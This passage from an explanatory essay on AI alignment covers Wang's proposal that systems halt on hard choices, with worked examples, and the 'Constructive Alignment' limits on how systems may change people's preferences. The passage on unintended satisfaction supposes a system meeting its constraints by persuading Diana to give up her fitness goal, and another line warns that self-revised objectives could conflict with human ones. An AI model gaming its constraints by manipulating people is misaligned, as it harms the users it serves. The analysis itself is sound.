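Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to repair preferences, for example by asking what people would want with full information, because these attempts rely on outside judgements about human flourishing. I think their own models would rely on such judgements too, though the designers would at least have to state them. Erik might describe skipping meals as self-discipline, which many people consider a value. The designers of a thick model would have to explain why that value doesn't justify what his app is doing. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly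 theoretical" and acknowledge that few implementations exist.

### Stopping at hard choices

Even with a good account of people's values, the hospital might not know which patient should get the kidney. Wang reports that Ruth Chang, in her 2024 book chapter *Human in the Loop!*, proposed that a machine facing such a hard choice should halt and wait for human input. Chang thinks there is always something wrong with settling such a choice arbitrarily, for example by tossing a coin.

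Chang and Wang agree that people can often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they come to prefer one option. Wang discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If he deliberated and decided to fight, he would partly remake himself. His new preference wouldn't have existed beforehand, so a learner couldn't have found it by studying his earlier choices. People therefore have a different role here than in an assistance game, where they already know the reward function and the system tries to discover it.

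To ask for help at the right time, a system has to recognise hard choices. Wang argues that current systems can't, because they are built to find the best option. A weighted sum of objectives is still a reward function, so it has the same limitation. Some systems instead discard an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. But this rule would keep both saving a stranger's life and eating a slice of cake, because the cake tastes better, even though the choice between them is easy.

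Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. Suppose the hospital accepts any weight from 45% to 55% on dependent children, with the rest on waiting time. One patient scores 8 for children and 4 for waiting, while the other scores 4 and 8. With 45% on children, their totals are 5.8 and 6.2. With 55%, the totals are reversed, so the system stops for human input. If an extra month of life adds 0.1 to the first patient's total, the rankings still differ, as the small-improvement test requires. If the improvement adds 0.5, every model ranks the first patient higher and the system can proceed.

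Wang assumes that several models in the set are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. This differs from Lazzati and Metelli's framework, which also uses a set but assumes that one reward function in it is correct. Someone still has to decide how wide the range of acceptable weights should be. If the hospital accepted anything from 40% to 60%, the improvement of 0.5 would no longer settle the choice, and the system would interrupt people more often. Wang offers the method as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test it.

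There may also be no time to ask. Wang points out that a self-driving car can't safely hand every hard choice to its driver, and that doing so would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. Waiting can also be harmful, since the man with the treatable addiction may relapse while the chatbot pauses for a committee to discuss his case. The system could instead revise its own objectives until it preferred one option, but Wang knows of no technology that lets AI systems do this as people do, and warns that the systems might adopt objectives that conflict with ours.

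If the reward models represent a person's two selves, the models disagree in both Bob's case and Diana's, so the system stops in both. A human reviewer who knew their stories could then leave Bob alone and approve the nudge for Diana. If the system asked Bob and Diana themselves, both would refuse. So the proposal distinguishes the two cases only if someone else decides, using information the system didn't have.

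### Limiting how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* proposes rules about the change itself. The system still tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but only within constraints on how it affects their preferences and beliefs. The paper describes five:

| Constraint | What it asks of the system | Does it separate Bob from Diana? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values | Possibly, if Diana's wish to rest conflicts with a goal of getting fit |
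| Reflective endorsement | Limit how much the person rejects the outcome afterwards | No, because both influenced selves approve |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast preferences move from a baseline | Only if the two have different baselines |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences | Yes, if the conspiracy theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve the person's options when their preferences are unclear | Not in the simple model, where both can return to their initial state |

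For bounded influence, the designer compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. With $d$ as a measure of distance and $\theta_t$ as the preferences at step $t$, the constraint is

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

where $B$ is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step separately, to prevent sudden changes.

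Suppose the baseline is doing nothing and the distance between a person's two states is 1. Each step that Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist uses 1 unit of the budget, as does each step that Diana spends energised. If the budget $B$ is 3, the system may change either of them for three steps. But *Constructive Alignment* allows the baseline to vary with the context and suggests that in education it could be a human tutor. If Diana's baseline were a human trainer who would have nudged her every time, an AI trainer that did the same would use none of its budget. The rule could then allow the nudges and still protect Bob, but this difference in treatment would depend on the designer's view of which human service makes a fair comparison.

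Epistemic integrity gives a more direct reason for treating Bob and Diana differently. Suppose natural Bob thinks a false theory has a 2% chance of being true, and the videos would raise this to 90%. If we measure his error as the square of that probability, the videos would raise it from 0.0004 to 0.81, so the constraint forbids them. Diana can exercise without acquiring any false beliefs. To apply the constraint, the system must estimate what Bob believes and have a reliable standard for judging whether it is true. *Constructive Alignment* limits the constraint to factual error and recommends caution where the evidence is limited. The constraint might not help the anxious man whose crime reports were all accurate.

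A system could satisfy some of these constraints in ways nobody intended. It could reduce the conflict between Diana's wish to rest and her goal of getting fit by persuading her to give up the goal. A tight limit on influence might prevent this, but it could also prevent the nudges, depending on how the designer measures distance.

The paper has no experiments and leaves the baselines, distance measures and limits for future work. It acknowledges that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction. With that baseline and a small budget, the chatbot would have to say little about treatment. A designer could instead use a good addiction counsellor as the baseline, but would first have to decide how hard a good counsellor pushes someone who doesn't want help.
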